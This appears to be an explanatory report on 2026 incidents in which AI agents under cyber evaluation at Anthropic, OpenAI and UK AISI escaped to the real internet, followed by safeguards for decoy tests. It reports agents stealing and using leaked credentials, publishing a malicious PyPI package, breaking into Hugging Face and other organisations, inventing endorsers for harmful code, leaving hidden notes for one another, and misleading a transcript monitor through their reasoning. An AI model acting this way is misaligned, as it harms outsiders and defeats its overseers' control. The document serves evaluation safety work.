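Anthropic gave Claude capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also gave OpenAI's models internet access, so one supplier's error can affect several developers.

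Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate among runs with an open connection may have been much higher. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

The three models in the original incidents behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the information from its invented target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the same company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It eventually recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, but never stopped for that reason. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

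Anthropic later replayed part of one of these runs with altered evidence. Proof that the company had existed for years only lowered the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. An instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but it wrongly assumed that any system it could reach that had the right name was part of the exercise.

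Inside the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it access to the real internet, so they were in effect working decoys. It then published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that Claude used to get into the company's database.

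Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then decided it was in a simulation and didn't seriously reconsider. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

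The third model, an internal research model, broke into another organisation's system after its own target had shut down on a timer. It then noticed a real company's name, decided that the company was out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If that rate held for each further ten actions, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions.

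Anthropic had also described the July incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, arguing that Claude thought the targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now describes the incidents as cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as a configuration error.

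### OpenAI: real keys along the way

OpenAI's incident began in ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal OpenAI service, an arrangement intended to reduce contact with the outside world. The service was connected to the internet and had security flaws that nobody knew about, so the environment was less isolated than OpenAI had assumed. In July 2026, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their tasks.

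The agents used real credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI (2026), these gave them access to four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information in the other two. OpenAI also found that agents had used a few such accounts in other evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

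This part of the incident is close to a decoy test, since the agents found other people's keys and had to decide whether to use them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described its use of a leaked Hugging Face token as "arguably unauthorized" but still wanted the solution. A decoy would have revealed the same willingness without harming the token's owner. However, decoys do not protect the real keys that an agent finds elsewhere.

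The agents also shared what they found by leaving notes for one another through the package service. OpenAI had given many of them the same credential for the service, which allowed them to do this although nobody had meant the service to carry messages. An evaluator should therefore check what a legitimate key permits as carefully as what a decoy permits.

Very difficult tasks contributed to the problem. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident. Agents may have discussed them more because they spent longer on them, but that is also a reason not to leave an agent working indefinitely on a task it can't finish.

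### UK AISI: internet access on purpose

UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents not to attack or deceive people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

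In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

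Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, a blog post about the disclosure, was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. They ran on isolated virtual machines, but those protected only UK AISI's own systems. As with Opus 4.7, an invented setting overlapped with something real. Willison reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report, which indicates that the agent had searched for words from its scenario, found the project and apparently mistook it for part of the task.

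Researchers disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes and that several companies' models behaved this way.

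UK AISI's evidence partly supports both. UK AISI had misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly thought it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope, which made the overreach more likely. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic simulated non-hacking jobs in software engineering, data work and system operations that an agent couldn't finish without probing or crossing its sandbox boundary. The share of runs in which a model tried to do so ranged from 0% for Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because Anthropic's automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent will stay inside a sandbox just because its task is routine.

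### Safeguards before the run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out what the company now requires of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The requirements cover cyber evaluations, but most would suit a decoy test with small changes.

The simplest safeguard is a decoy that gives no access to anything real, which the evaluator should confirm shortly before the test. Real keys should also be out of the agent's reach. For instance, Anthropic wants the key for the language model kept outside the sandbox, so an agent searching for Priya's token can't find a working credential instead.

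Evaluators should also use names and addresses that cannot belong to anyone else. Internet standards reserve web address endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register, and private network addresses that the public internet does not route. Nobody can reserve a company name this way. Opus 4.7 found its victim by looking for anything connected to the invented company, so an evaluator should search for the names of the company, its products and its staff before using them.

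An unregistered name can also be unsafe. Mythos 5 published its package under a name that appeared in the exercise's documents but that nobody had registered on PyPI. If a scenario has to mention a public package or account that doesn't exist, the evaluator can register the name first.

The whole test should run in a sealed environment. Anthropic requires cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default, with the model's own interface as the only outside connection. Siren deliberately weakened its inner sandbox but put it inside a sealed one. OpenAI's experience shows why every exception matters, since a service that delivers software to a sandbox is also a connection out of it. It is safer to copy the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and give each run its own copy, so that agents can't leave one another notes.

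Another option is to have a second language model imitate the results of the agent's commands, as Anthropic did in several follow-up tests. The commands never run, so they can't damage anything. But the imitation has to stay consistent for the whole task, and the Honeyval experiments showed that this is difficult for language models.

Before the test, evaluators should check that the model can't get out of the sandbox. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. In a test like Siren, where the inner sandbox has a deliberate flaw, this check should cover the outer sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm from inside the sandbox that it has no internet connection, since Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly assumed that theirs had none.

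Anthropic also requires that every task be solvable in principle, because agents look for other routes when a target is missing or broken. Many decoy tests break this rule deliberately, but they can still give the agent an acceptable way to finish, such as reporting that it lacks the necessary permission.

Anthropic tested something similar on its research model by replaying the run with a command that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. In the original run it had carried on, perhaps partly because it had no such way to stop.

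However, the exit has to work. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times and meanwhile broke into another organisation's system. An evaluator can prevent this by testing the exit before the run.

The last safeguard before the run is to tell the agent the scope of the test. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas the false claim gives the agent a reason to treat anything it reaches as part of the simulation.

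But instructions can become less effective as a run continues. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task made the model stop immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but the model stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already doing harm, so they may understate how well a rule works when it is given at the start. However, the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is a long time to rely on one sentence at the beginning.

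### Live monitoring and clean-up

If the barriers fail, someone has to notice in time to prevent harm. UK AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but they had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time.

OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In late May, a team saw agents leaving notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The break-in began two weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that, by Hugging Face's count, the agents then carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Nobody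 can review actions one by one at that speed, so a monitor needs to be able to end a run automatically.

Anthropic asks for a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

The monitor shouldn't rely too heavily on the agent's reasoning, which may mislead it. Anthropic ran a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But in the research model's incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it. An evaluator could therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning,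 and investigate a warning from either run.

In a decoy test, the monitor also has to distinguish the behaviour under study from a real emergency. If it ends a run when the agent opens Priya's folder, the evaluator won't see whether the agent would have used her token. In Siren, a monitor that stopped models at the first barrier would have hidden how rarely the recent models misused what they found. It is better for the monitor to let the agent continue while it can reach only decoys, and to end the run if the agent tries to get past the outer barrier.

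Clean-up matters because other people and agents can find whatever a run leaves behind. One of UK AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material and notify the people the agents had contacted.

Deleting the material is not always enough. The evaluator also has to close the route and cancel any accounts the agent created. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it unintentionally erased the agents' notes, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave notes.

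If an agent has read a real credential, the credential's owner should replace it. The transcript may also contain the full secret, so the evaluator should restrict who can see the saved evidence. The evaluator should then reset the environment before the next run. This also protects the results, because an agent that starts with another agent's notes is taking a different test, and its run isn't independent of the earlier one.

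### Where safety and realism conflict

A decoy key can be both harmless and believable. Running each test in a separate copy of the environment protects outsiders and keeps the runs independent. Giving the agent a working way to stop makes harm less likely and shows whether the agent would rather stop than exceed its permissions.

Making a test safer can also make it more realistic. In Anthropic's exercises, for example, an accurate prompt would have been safer and closer to ordinary work.

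The clearest conflict is between sealing off the network and imitating a normal office, because a sealed network is one sign of a test. Opening it would put strangers at risk, so the evaluator should keep it sealed and accept some loss of realism. Ending a run early also conflicts with learning what the agent would have done next.

Telling the agent what is in scope interferes with testing its own judgement only if the rule covers the decoy. A rule such as "Contact only the company's own servers" protects outsiders without telling the agent whether it may use the decoy, Priya's token. The rule could still make the agent more cautious in general, so the evaluator should use the same wording in every version of the task.

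The table gives the cost in realism of each safeguard and a way to reduce it.

| Safeguard | Cost in realism | How to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys that grant nothing | None until the agent tries the key, which then fails or opens only an imitation | Build an imitation service that accepts the key and gives consistent replies |
| Reserved names and addresses | An ending such as ".test" looks like a test | Use private network addresses and ".internal", an ending reserved for companies' internal networks |
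| Outer sealed environment | Outside services don't answer and new software can't be downloaded | Put copies of the necessary services and packages inside |
| Checks before the run | None during the run, but tasks with no acceptable ending are ruled out | Let the agent finish by reporting what it lacks |
| Explicit scope | The agent has less to judge for itself and may become more cautious | Phrase the outer limit as an ordinary company rule that doesn't mention the decoy |
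| Live monitoring that can end the run | None if the agent can't see it, but a run that ends early shows less | End the run only when the agent tries to pass the outer barrier |
| Clean-up between runs | A newly reset workspace may have too little history | Restore a saved copy that includes old files and unfinished work |
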